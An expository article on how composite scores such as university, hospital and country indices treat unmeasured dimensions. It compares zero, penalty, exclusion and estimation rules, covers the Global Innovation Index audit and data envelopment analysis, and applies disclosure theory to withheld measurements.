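# How composite scores treat dimensions that cannot be measured, and the incentives this creates

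## What a composite score is and why a dimension may have no measurement

A composite score combines several properties into one number. Newspapers publish such scores for universities, governments for hospitals, employers for their staff, and international bodies for countries. Most are weighted averages. The scorer puts each property on a common scale, decides how much each should count, and adds up the weighted values. The sum needs a value for every property, but quite often one does not exist or does not reach the scorer, who must then decide how to treat the missing value. That decision changes the score. Because the people and organisations being assessed can usually find out what the decision is, it can also change what they reveal, what they pay to measure and what they work on.

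A *dimension* is one property that the evaluator wants the composite score to reflect. The *evaluator* is whoever designs the score or acts on it. The *agent* is the person, organisation or system that receives the score and can respond to the scoring rule. An *unmeasured dimension* is one with no usable measurement at the time of scoring, whatever the cause.

### The weighted average and its uses

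Suppose a composite covers n dimensions. Write x₁ for the agent's value on dimension 1, x₂ for its value on dimension 2 and so on, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the weights. The composite score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where no weight is negative and w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1.

The values must share a scale, since adding minutes of waiting to survival rates would be meaningless. A common method sets the worst value at 0 and the best at 100 and places the rest in proportion between them.

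Suppose a hospital scores 80 out of 100 for survival (weight 0.5), 60 for waiting times (weight 0.3) and 70 for patients' comfort (weight 0.2). Its composite score is 40 + 18 + 14 = 72. The weights also determine how much of one dimension offsets another, so a gain of five points on waiting times would offset a loss of three on survival. If the comfort score is missing, the known part comes to 58, and the true composite lies somewhere between 58 and 78, depending on how comfortable the patients are. The width of that range is the weight of the missing dimension times the length of the scale, and only further information or an assumption can narrow it. A *missing-value rule* sets how an unmeasured dimension enters the composite. It produces a single number despite the gap, and the common rules (a zero, a penalty, leaving the dimension out, an estimate) produce different numbers.

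The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a widely used manual for building composite scores of countries. Its running example is the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations score with four dimensions and two indicators for each. The indicators for the creation of technology are patents per head and royalty income from abroad. Both are *proxies*, measurable quantities used in place of a dimension nobody measures directly. A country may be inventive in ways that lead to neither patents nor royalties, so a dimension can be unmeasured even when there is data for every indicator.

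The handbook leaves unresolved the long-running debate over whether anyone should build composites. Opponents object that the weights are arbitrary, while supporters reply that a single summary figure captures something real and gets the attention of the press and policy makers. One of the drawbacks the OECD lists is that a composite may lead to inappropriate policies if it ignores dimensions of performance that are difficult to measure.

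How much a blank matters depends on how the evaluator uses the score. In a ranking, only the order matters, so the treatment of one agent's blank also affects its neighbours' positions. When payment depends on the score, the level matters. The hospital above would receive a bonus that starts at 55 points whatever its true comfort value, but it would need a comfort value of at least 85 to receive one that starts at 75. When the score guides a choice, such as a parent's choice of school, the agent only needs to score higher than the alternatives.

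### Five causes of a gap

Empty cells in a table all look the same, but their causes differ in who could fill the cell. This matters because a reward or penalty can only influence someone who can act on it.

Sometimes a measurement exists but the agent being scored withholds it, as when a job applicant does badly on a language test and leaves the result off the CV. The applicant could supply the result at once and with almost no effort, but the employer could obtain it only by making it a condition of applying or by getting it from the examining body. Governments can also withhold bad results. Domínguez-Torreiro (2019), in *Step 3 (Part II)*, a set of training slides from the Joint Research Centre, warns that simply ignoring missing data "might encourage countries not to report bad performances".

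A restaurant guide that awards points for speed of delivery will have a blank for every restaurant that does not deliver. Measurement cannot fill the blank because the dimension does not apply and there is no value to find. The restaurant could start a delivery service, but that would change the restaurant itself. It would be easier for the guide's editor to score restaurants that deliver and those that do not on separate forms. The boundary of this category is not always clear. One of Domínguez-Torreiro's examples of missing data is a crop experiment with no recorded yield for plots where the seeds did not germinate. A statistician may treat that yield as missing or inapplicable, though a farmer would probably call it zero.

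A dimension that could be measured may also have no measurement because nobody has paid for one. For example, the owner of an old house does not know how much heat it loses if no one has ordered a survey. The owner, a prospective buyer or a public body could pay for one. Who does depends on who expects to gain, and an owner who suspects a bad result has little reason to pay. Unlike the job applicant, this owner has no number to hide, but an outsider cannot easily tell a house that was never surveyed from one whose owner has kept a bad result private.

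A dimension can also lack a usable measurement because the data are too noisy. If a surgeon performs 20 operations of a certain kind in a year, each with a true 5 per cent risk of death, the chance of a year without a death is about 36 per cent. For a colleague with twice the risk, it is still 12 per cent, so one year's death rate is a poor guide to skill. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many operations, and a surgeon should not seek out patients just to improve the statistics. The evaluator can pool several years or several surgeons, but the pooled figure then reflects older performance or a broader group than the evaluator wanted. The evaluator also decides how noisy a figure can be before it no longer counts as a measurement.

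Finally, a dimension may have no agreed unit. Most families choosing a nursing home care about how kind the staff are, but no accepted unit exists for saying that one home is twice as kind as another. Disclosure and money are not enough to close this gap. A home can commission a survey of its residents, but the result remains a proxy the home chose until evaluators and other homes accept it. One agent acting alone can do little more than propose a method, because closing the gap requires agreement, which a profession or standards body might reach or a powerful evaluator might impose.

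An *unmeasurable dimension* is an unmeasured dimension for which nobody can currently produce a usable measurement at acceptable cost. Kindness in nursing homes probably qualifies, as do dimensions with the noisiest measurements. An unmeasurable dimension can become measurable, as warmth did once people built thermometers and agreed on a scale.

The causes also differ in how much data they remove. Withholding tends to remove single cells from the table, while the lack of a unit of measurement removes a whole column, which the designer will then usually leave out. Domínguez-Torreiro advises dropping an indicator and considering an alternative if fewer than half of the units being scored have valid data on it. The 2019 Global Innovation Index, which ranked 129 countries, used a threshold of roughly 75 countries with data for each indicator. Such thresholds are a sensible protection against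 guesswork, but they also remove some hard-to-measure dimensions before any missing-value rule applies. They give agents some collective power too, because a dimension is dropped for everyone if enough of them withhold data on it.

### Missing at random, and missing because of the value

Statisticians sort gaps in another way. They ask what the chance of a blank depends on, and Domínguez-Torreiro sets out the three standard answers.

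Values are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a blank is unrelated to any value in the table. They are *missing at random* if the chance depends only on values the evaluator can see. In symbols, P(blank | seen values, unseen values) = P(blank | seen values). Despite the name, such gaps can follow a strong pattern. Suppose people with little schooling skip the income question more often, and the survey records everybody's schooling. Income is then missing at random if, among people with the same schooling, the blanks are unrelated to income. Values are *not missing at random* if the chance of a blank depends on the unseen value itself even after the evaluator accounts for all the seen values, as when people skip the question because of what they earn.

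Suppose four restaurants have true hygiene marks of 90, 70, 50 and 30, which average 60. If a lottery removes two of the marks, the remaining two will average 60 over many repetitions, so an evaluator who fills the blanks with their average makes errors that cancel out in the long run. If inspectors tend to skip villages, the evaluator can still estimate a village restaurant's missing mark from the village restaurants they did inspect. But if the owners of the two worst restaurants take down their certificates, the visible marks average 80 and the hidden ones average 40, so filling the blanks with 80 gives those two restaurants double their true average.

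An evaluator can seldom tell from the data alone which case applies. Domínguez-Torreiro notes in a set of slides that there is generally no accurate way to test whether values are missing at random. Such a test would need the missing values. The same slides include an extract from the 2019 Global Talent Competitiveness Index, with 25 countries and 19 indicators scored from 0 to 100. The last indicator is blank for 13 of the countries. Those 13 average 41.5 on the first indicator, while the other 12 average 67.6. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show whether weaker countries have poorer statistical offices or withhold poor results, and the two explanations call for very different treatment.

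According to the slides, methods designed for values missing at random are "still pretty good" when that assumption fails. This may well hold for a household survey, where a respondent gains nothing from how a statistician fills a blank. There is reason to doubt that it holds for scoring, because an agent who knows the method can use that knowledge to decide what to leave blank.

Withheld measurements are the typical case of values not missing at random. Measurements that nobody has paid for may or may not be missing at random. A regional inspectorate short of funds leaves gaps that depend on the region, but an owner who avoids a survey because they suspect a defect leaves a gap that depends on the condition of the house. Gaps caused by noise depend mostly on the number of cases, which the evaluator can see. This classification does not fit a dimension that does not apply, because no value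 is missing. It also does not help with a dimension that has no agreed unit, because no agent has a recorded value from which to estimate the others.

### Yankelovich's four steps

The best-known description of what evaluators do with unmeasured dimensions comes from the American social scientist Daniel Yankelovich. He called it the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, who was famous for managing by numbers. Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* gives his account in four steps. The first is to measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine "as far as it goes". The second is to "disregard that which can't be measured or give it an arbitrary quantitative value", which he thought artificial and misleading. The third, which he called blindness, is to presume that what is hard to measure is not very important. The fourth,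 which he called suicide, is to say that it does not exist.

The second step already contains two rules for missing values. The evaluator can disregard the dimension, which leaves it out of the sum, or give it an arbitrary value, such as zero or the middle of the scale, that no measurement supports. The third and fourth steps describe what the evaluator comes to believe afterwards. The evaluator concludes that the omitted term's weight should have been zero, and eventually forgets that the dimension was ever on the list. Later writers often keep only the belief. O’Mahony (2017), who applies the fallacy to hospital mortality data and health-service targets, summarizes it as "if it cannot be measured, it is not important", which is the third step without the second. Yankelovich's steps also describe only the evaluator and omit the agent, who may be the reason the measurement is missing.

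The source of the passage is not entirely certain. Today in Science History traces it to "Interpreting the New Life Styles", an article in the magazine *Sales Management* (15 November 1971, page 26). An earlier version seems to have been a speech, "The New Odds", to the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971. Two other documents support the claim that the speech took place, but they don't confirm its wording. The record of Zornow's talk *The Meaning of Marketing* (1971) places another speaker at the club on the same day. Nason and Armstrong (1972), in *Role Conflict*, mention a speech by Yankelovich to the club and cite the *Wall Street Journal* of 24 November 1971, but they report only his finding that public confidence in business had fallen. Many copies of the passage instead cite a 1972 study called *Corporate Priorities*. The usual link with the Vietnam War is also uncertain.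 According to a reader's comment on the online newsletter Sketchplanations, Yankelovich took the name in the *Sales Management* article from his work with the Ford Motor Company when McNamara was there. This is weak evidence, although it fits an audience of marketers.

The wording also varies in a way that affects the meaning. In the magazine text, the second step concerns what "can't be measured". George Goodman, who wrote as Adam Smith, uses the same phrase in his book *Supermoney*, according to a reader's copy in Goodreads' *Supermoney Quotes*. A widely circulated version says "can't be easily measured" instead. Both wordings cover kindness in the nursing home, but only the one with "easily" also covers the old house whose heat loss nobody has paid to survey.

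## Zero, penalty, exclusion and estimate compared

In Yankelovich's second step, the evaluator either disregards what cannot be measured or gives it an arbitrary value. In a weighted average, dropping a dimension or deducting a penalty for it gives the same score as entering a particular number for that dimension. That number is the *imputed value*, the measured value that would give the agent the same composite score as the missing-value rule does. Anyone who knows the weights and the measured values can work it out, even if it doesn't appear in the published method.

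### Finding the imputed value

Suppose a composite score combines three dimensions, each scored from 0 to 100, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. An agent scores 80 on the first and 60 on the second, and nobody has measured the third. The measured dimensions contribute 32 + 18 = 50 points, so if the third had the value v, the composite score would be 50 + 0.3v.

In general, write K for the weighted sum of the measured dimensions and m for the weight of the unmeasured one. For any score S that a rule produces,

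S = K + mv, so v = (S − K) / m.

If m is above zero, this equation has exactly one solution, so every rule that yields a single score has an imputed value. With several blanks, m is their combined weight and v is the value that would produce the same score if it filled every blank.

Counting the unmeasured dimension as zero gives S = K and v = 0. *Exclusion* means dropping that dimension and rescaling the remaining weights so that they sum to one. Here the weights become 0.4/0.7 and 0.3/0.7, and the score is 50/0.7 = 71.4. The general formula gives v = [K/(1 − m) − K] / m, which simplifies to K/(1 − m), the exclusion score. Exclusion therefore treats the agent as if it had scored its weighted average from the measured dimensions on the missing one. A penalty of d points on the exclusion score lowers the imputed value v by d/m. If an estimate e fills the gap instead, v = e.

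| Rule | Composite score | Imputed value | Imputed value in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusion | 71.4 | 71.4 | K/(1 − m) |
| Exclusion, then a deduction of 5 points | 66.4 | 54.8 | K/(1 − m) − d/m |
| Estimate of 50 | 65 | 50 | e |

The imputed value is the break-even point between reporting a dimension and leaving it unmeasured. A rival with the same 80 and 60 and a measured 60 on the third dimension has a composite score of 68. That rival beats our agent under every rule in the table except exclusion, because 60 is below the 71.4 that exclusion imputes but above the other imputed values. Under exclusion, an agent who privately knows that its third value is below 71.4 gains by not reporting it.

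If the true third value is x, imputing v puts the composite off by m(v − x). With a true value of 40, the correct score would be 62, so zero gives a score 12 points too low, exclusion 9.4 too high and the estimate 3 too high. Each rule can bias the score, and their ranking by accuracy depends on x.

Penalties are easy to misjudge because the formula divides them by the missing dimension's weight. A five-point penalty lowers the imputed value by 16.7 points when the weight is 0.3 and by 100 points when it is 0.05. In the second case, an agent averaging 71.4 elsewhere would have an imputed value of −28.6, and would do better with the worst possible measurement than with none. In the worked example, the penalty would have to exceed 21.4 points to have that effect. A designer who wants equal severity across dimensions can make the penalty proportional to the missing weight, m. For instance, a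 penalty of 20m always puts the imputed value 20 points below the agent's average.

### Exclusion and estimates draw on different data

Under exclusion, two agents missing the same dimension can have very different imputed values for it. An agent with 40 and 30 on the measured dimensions scores 35.7, so its imputed value is half that of the agent with 80 and 60. This may be reasonable if agents who do well on some dimensions tend to do well on the others, but it is hard to defend if the dimensions are unrelated or if doing better on one tends to mean doing worse on another, as is often true of speed and care.

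Most large composites also group their dimensions, so the score depends on the level at which the designer excludes the unmeasured one. Suppose the unmeasured dimension is grouped with the one on which the agent scored 60. Excluding it within the group gives the group a score of 60, and the composite is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60 = 68. If the unmeasured dimension is instead grouped with the one on which the agent scored 80, the composite is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74. The data and weights are the same in both cases, so the six-point difference comes entirely from the grouping.

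Excluding a missing indicator in effect fills the gap using the agent's results on other indicators. The simplest estimates instead use other agents' results on the same indicator. FIND's *Imputation*, the manual for an index-building app, lists four of these: the mean or median of all agents with data, and the mean or median of a group, such as countries with similar incomes. The agent's results on other indicators don't affect these estimates, except where they affect its group.

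More complex methods use both rows and columns. The *nearest-neighbour* method (k-NN) fills an agent's gap with the average value from the k agents whose known values are most similar to its own. The *expectation–maximisation* algorithm (EM) starts from provisional values, estimates the averages and correlations in the table, uses them to predict the missing values, and repeats until the estimates stabilise.

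In the extract from the 2019 Global Talent Competitiveness Index in Domínguez-Torreiro's slides, the country labelled unit 19 has no value on the last of eight indicators in its group. Its other seven average 50.7, so exclusion within the group has the same effect as scoring it 50.7 on the missing indicator. The 12 countries in the extract that do have data on the indicator average only 23.1, with a median of 13.5, and the EM estimate for unit 19 is 11.0. Exclusion implies a much higher value because it doesn't reflect how low most countries score on this indicator. With equal weights, the country's group average would be 50.7 under exclusion, 47.3 with the column mean, 45.8 with the EM estimate and 44.4 with a zero. These differences are small only because the indicator carries one-eighth of the weight.

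Eight of EM's 13 estimates for that indicator are below zero, although the scale starts at zero, and the lowest is −26.2. Domínguez-Torreiro recommends either capping such values at the ends of the scale or replacing them with nearest-neighbour estimates. Capping would give these countries a zero, the same result as scoring missing data as zero.

The Joint Research Centre, which co-wrote the OECD handbook, also teaches index builders how to choose among these methods. According to Domínguez-Torreiro, EM needs correlations of about 0.6 to predict well. Nearest-neighbour imputation suits tables with weaker correlations, preferably with few neighbours, such as three. Imputations are often unreliable once more than 40 per cent of the table is missing. An agent should have data on at least 65 to 75 per cent of the indicators in each dimension, because good overall coverage can hide a dimension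 with almost no data.

He also advises against using different methods for different indicators, though he accepts that this is sometimes unavoidable. One of his examples, the 2019 Cultural and Creative Cities Monitor, had 1,064 missing values. Its developers filled the 37 per cent that concerned trust and perceptions of foreigners with the average of cities in the same country. For the rest, they used the three cities closest in population, economic output and employment. This is statistically sensible, but it means that a city's imputed score for trust depends entirely on other cities in its country.

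A single estimate also doesn't show how uncertain it is. *Multiple imputation* fills the table several times with different plausible values to show this uncertainty. If three rounds put the third dimension of the worked example at 30, 50 and 70, the composite scores are 59, 65 and 71. An evaluator can publish the average, 65, and the spread. The reliability of the spread depends on the model that generated the values, which is fitted to data from agents who did supply it.

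### What a zero means

Counting a missing measurement as zero gives it the lowest possible score on a scale from 0 to 100 where more is better, but the meaning of that score depends on where the scale begins. If the designer sets the worst observed value at 0, an agent with a missing measurement scores the same as the worst agent on record. For hospital survival, that score might still mean that 95 patients in 100 survive.

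Entering zero for a missing dimension is lenient on *standardised* scores. Standardising a dimension means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so an average agent scores 0 and an agent one standard deviation below average scores −1. A blank entered as zero therefore receives the column mean. If an agent scores −1 on both measured dimensions, with the weights of the worked example, exclusion gives −1 and zero gives −0.7. Zero is thus more generous than exclusion to a weak agent, though it was far harsher on the other scale. A software default that writes zeros into blank cells can change from a severe penalty to an advantage for weak agents if the normalisation step changes.

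The effect of entering a blank as zero also depends on whether the dimension is a benefit or a harm. Suppose the third dimension is a harm h, such as pollution, and the evaluator subtracts it, so that S = 50 − 0.3h. The composite then lies between 20 and 50, and a blank entered as zero gives 50, the best possible score. When the third dimension was a benefit, 50 was the lowest possible score. An analyst who leaves an unquantified harm out of a sum of costs and benefits also treats it as zero.

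Rescaling the other weights makes matters worse here. Dividing 50 by 0.7 gives 71.4, which is equivalent to assuming a harm of −71.4, a value no factory can achieve. The usual remedy is to convert the harm h into a good, 100 − h, before aggregating. Entering a zero is then equivalent to assuming the greatest possible harm, and excluding the dimension is equivalent to assuming a harm of 28.6.

Some designers use a weighted *geometric mean*, which multiplies the values instead of adding them, so that strength on one dimension offsets weakness on another less fully:

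G = x₁^0.4 × x₂^0.3 × x₃^0.3.

In a weighted geometric mean, a single zero makes the composite score zero, whatever the agent achieved on the other dimensions. Exclusion gives (80^0.4 × 60^0.3)^(1/0.7), or about 70.7, close to its result in the arithmetic mean. An estimate of 50 gives 63.7. The gap between zero and exclusion is 70.7 points, compared with 21.4 in the arithmetic mean.

Whether the scale starts at 0 or 1 also matters a great deal. Entering a 1 for the blank gives a geometric mean of 19.7, so one point on the third dimension adds almost 20 points to the composite, compared with 0.3 in the arithmetic mean. The imputed value for the geometric mean is (G/K)^(1/m), where K is now the product of the measured terms. Under exclusion, it equals the geometric mean of the measured values.

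### The audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index

How much the choice of rule matters depends on how much data is missing. The Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking of economies from the World Intellectual Property Organization, is a useful case because outside statisticians recompute it under other rules. *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) examined the 2025 edition, which covers 139 economies and 78 indicators. The 2026 edition covers the same number of economies and 79 indicators, according to WAM's *China ranks 10th in WIPO Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026).

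The index's developers have always declined to estimate missing data. They average the available indicators, a method they defend as transparent and easy to replicate. The auditors call it "shadow" imputation because, in an arithmetic average, it amounts to filling each gap with the mean of the other indicators in its group. They add that the available indicators may dominate an incomplete group and bias an economy's rank up or down. They also repeat the Joint Research Centre's warning about economies leaving low values unreported.

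The developers limit the damage with a coverage rule. An economy enters the ranking only if it has at least 66 per cent of the indicators in each half of the index, or 35 of the 53 inputs to innovation and 17 of the 25 outputs. It must also have enough data for two of the three groups in every pillar, the index's name for its seven main dimensions. Of the 139 economies, 110 have at least 80 per cent of the data. Two indicators have less data than Domínguez-Torreiro's rule of thumb would allow. Loans from microfinance institutions have data for 47 per cent of economies, and the size of the entertainment and media market has data for 45 per cent.

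Lagüera González and colleagues then recomputed the index 5,000 times. For each run, they randomly chose one of three treatments of missing data (the developers' exclusion, EM or nearest neighbours), an arithmetic or a geometric average, and a set of weights for the seven pillars. Every pillar score was above zero, so the geometric average caused no trouble. For each economy, the auditors report the range of ranks that covers 90 per cent of the runs.

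For 85 of the 139 economies, that range is narrower than 10 positions. For seven it is wider than 20: Bahrain, Seychelles, Botswana, Brunei Darussalam, Ghana, Madagascar and Malawi. Brunei, officially 88th, has a range of 33 positions. Seychelles and Malawi are among the six economies that joined the ranking since the 2024 edition. The audit's conclusion lists five economies as sensitive, but only Brunei and Madagascar are among these seven, so part of its text may come from an earlier edition.

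These ranges mix three sources of uncertainty. When the auditors held the weights fixed and changed only the treatment of gaps and the averaging formula, only one economy, Botswana, moved more than 20 positions in the overall index. That is fairly strong evidence that exclusion, EM and nearest neighbours lead to much the same ranking when coverage is high. The auditors attribute this stability to the coverage rule, which the developers adopted in 2016 on the Joint Research Centre's own advice. In editions up to that year, more than 40 economies had ranges wider than 20 positions. Some of the improvement must come from removing the economies with the least data, which doesn't improve what is known about innovation in those economies.

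The test also covers only one family of assumptions, since all three treatments place a missing value near what the available data suggest. The auditors did not try a zero, a penalty or any other rule that assumes missing values are systematically worse than that. An economy with the minimum coverage lacks 18 inputs and 8 outputs. If every indicator counted equally within its half of the index, about a third of the total weight would belong to indicators with no data, and the true composite could lie anywhere in a range of 33 points. The simulations give narrow ranges because they exclude nearly all of those possibilities.

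### Publishing the range

An evaluator can also publish the full range of possible scores instead of picking a value, like the hospital's 58 to 78 when its comfort score was missing. The ends of such a range are the *worst-case bounds*. On a scale from 0 to 100, they are K and K + 100m, or 50 and 80 in the worked example.

de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, built a composite on this principle. They score the websites of shops, hotels and airlines on how well AI programs that buy on a customer's behalf can use them. Twenty metrics in five groups make up the score, and each planned test ends as a pass, a fail or an unknown. *Coverage* is the weight of the tests with a known result, or 1 − m. The observed score is the passed weight divided by the coverage, which is exclusion under another name. The team never publishes it without the coverage and the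 bounds.

In their pilot, a hotel and a subscription service both had an observed score of 50.0. A barrier against automated visitors hid the hotel's offers and policies, so its coverage was only 15 per cent, with bounds of 7.5 and 92.5. The subscription service had coverage of 90 per cent and bounds of 45 and 55. Under exclusion alone, the two would have tied, although the testers had seen most of the subscription service's site and very little of the hotel's.

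The benchmark also has rules for what counts as unknown or not applicable. If a tester completes the prescribed search and finds no refund terms, the site fails that test, because their absence is itself a finding. A barrier counts as a failure on the access tests it blocks and as an unknown on tests of the content behind it. Assessors can mark a test as not applicable only under a rule for that type of business, so they can't remove inconvenient tests one by one.

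Bounds represent the uncertainty accurately, but they often leave agents unranked. Suppose the agent with 80 and 60 is compared with one that has 70 and 50, and both lack a third measurement. The first scores higher on both measured dimensions, but the order remains open because their ranges, 50 to 80 and 43 to 73, overlap. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues rank only sites with coverage of at least 90 per cent overall and 80 per cent in each group of metrics. In an automated assessment of 330 online shops, 115 met this requirement in at least one of two modes of access. The rule can leave a site unranked even when its bounds are narrow. A resort in the pilot had 95 per cent coverage and bounds of 61.25 and 66.25, but it went unranked because one of the four tests in a group was unknown, which reduced that group's coverage to 75 per cent. The designers describe their thresholds as proposals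 and have not yet tested whether the scores predict anything about actual purchases.

The bounds are not confidence intervals, and they give no reason to think the middle is more likely than the ends. A reader who takes 65, the midpoint of 50 and 80, is imputing a score of 50 for the missing dimension. The approach also needs a scale with a minimum and a maximum. Standardised scores have neither, so a single missing value leaves the composite unbounded unless the designer caps the scale. With a geometric mean, the bounds in the worked example run from 0 to 78.5, a range too wide to be very useful.

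### Blank entries when each agent has its own weights

In the methods so far, the evaluator fixes the weights. In *data envelopment analysis*, a method for comparing the performance of organisations, each agent receives the weights that make its own score as high as possible. The only limit is that no agent may score above 1 under those weights. Economists who build country indices this way call the approach "benefit of the doubt".

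The difference between zero and exclusion can disappear when each agent is scored with the weights most favourable to it. In *Modeling Blank Data Entries in Data Envelopment Analysis* (Kuosmanen, 2002), the analyst replaces a blank with a suitable dummy value, which is zero for a dimension where more is better, and the model drops it automatically. Weight on a zero adds nothing to the agent's score and uses up some of the room under the limit, so the most favourable weight is zero.

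If the worked example also includes two fully measured rivals, one with 70 on all three dimensions and one with 100, 50 and 60, the best weights for our agent are about 0.0057, 0.0086 and 0. These weights give both rivals a score of exactly 1 and our agent 0.971. A measured 30 on the third dimension would leave our agent's score unchanged, because the best weight for that dimension would still be zero. Only a value above 64 would raise the score. The threshold is 64 because 0.571 of the first rival plus 0.4 of the second gives 80, 60 and 64, which equals our agent's values on the two measured dimensions. Free weights therefore don't imply a single imputed value for the blank, since any number from 0 to 64 gives the same score.

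Evaluators rarely allow such freedom, since an agent could then put all its weight on its one good result. They usually add bounds, for instance that every weight must be at least a tenth of every other. A zero in the blank cell then lowers the score to 0.921, because the agent has to put some weight on it. Kuosmanen solves this by relaxing the bounds wherever data are missing. The analyst multiplies both sides of each bound by the two data values it concerns. The multiplication cancels out if both values are positive, but if one is a zero that stands for a blank, the bound becomes 0 ≤ 0 and restricts nothing.

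This restores the score of 0.971. In the example, a blank now has exactly the same effect on the score as a measured 64. An agent's low measured value must count toward its score at some weight, while a blank need not.

The modification treats every blank the same way, whatever its cause. Zhu, Rouse and colleagues object that an output that exists but is unknown differs from one that an organisation deliberately does not produce. *Data Envelopment Analysis with Nonhomogeneous DMUs* (a DMU, or decision-making unit, is a scored organisation) gives the example of plants in one industry that do not all make the same products. As with the restaurants that do not deliver, a product that a plant does not make has no value to find, so excluding it is easier to justify than excluding a country's statistic that exists but has not reached the evaluator.

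Cherchye and Kuosmanen (2002), in *Benchmarking Sustainable Development*, applied the method to countries, combining 14 existing indices of sustainable development. Only 15 countries had a value on all 14, so Cherchye and Kuosmanen accepted any country with at least six, which gave them 154. They entered the missing values as zeros so that the model would discard them. They subtracted the poverty indices from 1 beforehand so that higher always meant better.

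They suspected that missing data affected the results in both directions. It may partly explain Luxembourg's low rank, which is consistent with the scoring method, since a country cannot put weight on a strength that nobody has recorded. They also warned that scores across the whole sample might be biased upwards, because a country's lack of data in some area may itself be a sign of problems there.

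## What an evaluator should infer when a measurement is withheld

How strongly a missing value suggests a problem depends on why it is missing and on what the agent expected the evaluator to conclude. Suppose an evaluator has announced no rule for missing values and fills each one in with the average value of the agents who would stay silent. An agent with a measurement discloses it only if it is higher than that average. The average depends on which agents stay silent, and agents decide whether to stay silent by guessing the average. When the evaluator's choice and the agents' choices are consistent with each other, economists call the pair an *equilibrium*.

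### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in a paper of the same year, showed that under certain conditions silence can only mean the lowest value. The argument has five premises:

1. The agent has a measurement.
2. Others can verify it, so the agent may keep quiet but cannot lie.
3. Disclosure is free.
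4. The evaluator knows all of this.
5. The evaluator draws the right conclusion from it.

Suppose the agents' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the evaluator imputed 50 to every silent agent, everyone above 50 would disclose, and those still silent would average 25. If the evaluator then imputed 25, everyone between 25 and 50 would disclose, and the average would fall to 12.5. After ten rounds it would be below 0.1. This process, called *unravelling*, stops only at zero, because an imputed value t is stable only if it equals the average of the agents below it, which is t/2, and that requires t = 0. Agents and evaluators who follow this reasoning to its end can start at zero without going through the rounds.

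The result holds even if values aren't evenly spread. An agent stays silent only if the evaluator assigns it at least its actual value. The evaluator assigns every silent agent the group's average, which can be at least as high as every member's value only if all those values are equal. That shared value must be the lowest, because any agent with a lower value would also have stayed silent.

Grossman gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold between 0 and 100 apples. A buyer who sees no label can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" on it. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, so a vague claim gains the seller nothing. If a hospital reports only that its survival score is above 60, the evaluator should treat the score as barely above 60.

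Grossman thought the result fairly obvious for competing sellers, since good ones would want to stand out from bad ones. He found it remarkable that it also holds for a monopolist who will never deal with the customer again. The argument can therefore apply to a composite score even when there is only one agent and no rivals. Grossman also asked whether the law should force sellers to disclose or only forbid them to lie, and under his premises a ban on lying is enough.

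This argument is the strongest theoretical case for scoring a withheld dimension at the bottom of the scale. But it only justifies the lowest value consistent with everything else the evaluator knows about the agent. If regulators close every hospital that scores below 30 for survival, the evaluator should assign 30 rather than zero to a hospital that withholds its survival score, even when all five premises hold.

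The argument also does not apply to many dimensions that nobody can measure, because it requires claims that can be verified. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. The doctor could explain his research on ulcers instead, but that might take four years of medical training. The kindness of nursing-home staff is closer to the doctor's claim. A home with kind staff cannot prove that they are kind, so a home's silence carries no information and the best estimate for every home is the overall average.

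In Grossman's account, a warranty can substitute for verification. Buyers may be unable to check how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can easily see whether it breaks down, so rational buyers suspect the quality of a car sold with less than a full warranty against breakdown. This reasoning requires the chance of the guaranteed event to depend only on quality. A nursing home's promise to refund the fees of any resident who leaves within three months would not meet that condition, because residents also leave when their families move or their health changes.

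### When some agents have nothing to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not future earnings. To explain this, he drops the assumption that the agent always has a measurement. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or withholding information, so a manager with bad news can pass for an uninformed one.

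Write u for the share of agents without a measurement, and assume for now that the lack of one is unrelated to an agent's true value. These agents then average 50. Agents who have a measurement below the imputed value t also stay silent. They make up a share (1 − u)(t/100) of all agents, and they average t/2. In equilibrium, t is the average of the two groups combined:

t = [50u + (1 − u)(t/100)(t/2)] / [u + (1 − u)(t/100)].

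Multiplying out gives (1 − u)(t/100)² + 2u(t/100) − u = 0, and the positive solution is

t = 100√u / (1 + √u).

The imputed value is 41.4 if half of the agents have no measurement and 24.0 if a tenth have none. The last column of the table applies these values to the agent with 80 and 60 on its measured dimensions and a weight of 0.3 on the missing one. It assumes that the missing dimension is unrelated to the other two.

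| Agents without a measurement | Imputed value | Agents who stay silent | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 50 |
| 1% | 9.1 | 10% | 52.7 |
| 10% | 24.0 | 31.6% | 57.2 |
| 25% | 33.3 | 50% | 60.0 |
| 50% | 41.4 | 70.7% | 62.4 |

When even a few agents really lack a measurement, many others can conceal theirs. If u is the share of agents who lack a measurement, the share who stay silent is √u, and the proportion of silent agents who really have no measurement is also √u. For example, if one agent in a hundred lacks a measurement, one in ten stays silent, and nine out of ten silent agents are hiding a measurement. Even then, the evaluator should impute 9.1 to silent agents, not 0.

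Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed Dye's model and derived a general equation for the cut-off. For evenly spread values it becomes

u(50 − t) = (1 − u)t²/200.

The left side is what agents without a measurement lose by receiving t when their average is 50, and the right side is what the concealing agents gain. If 10 of 100 agents have no measurement, they lose an average of 26 points each. About 22 others withhold low results and gain an average of 12 points each, so the total loss and the total gain are both about 260 points. The evaluator's estimate is right for the silent group as a whole, but it transfers points from agents who could not measure to agents who chose to withhold their results.

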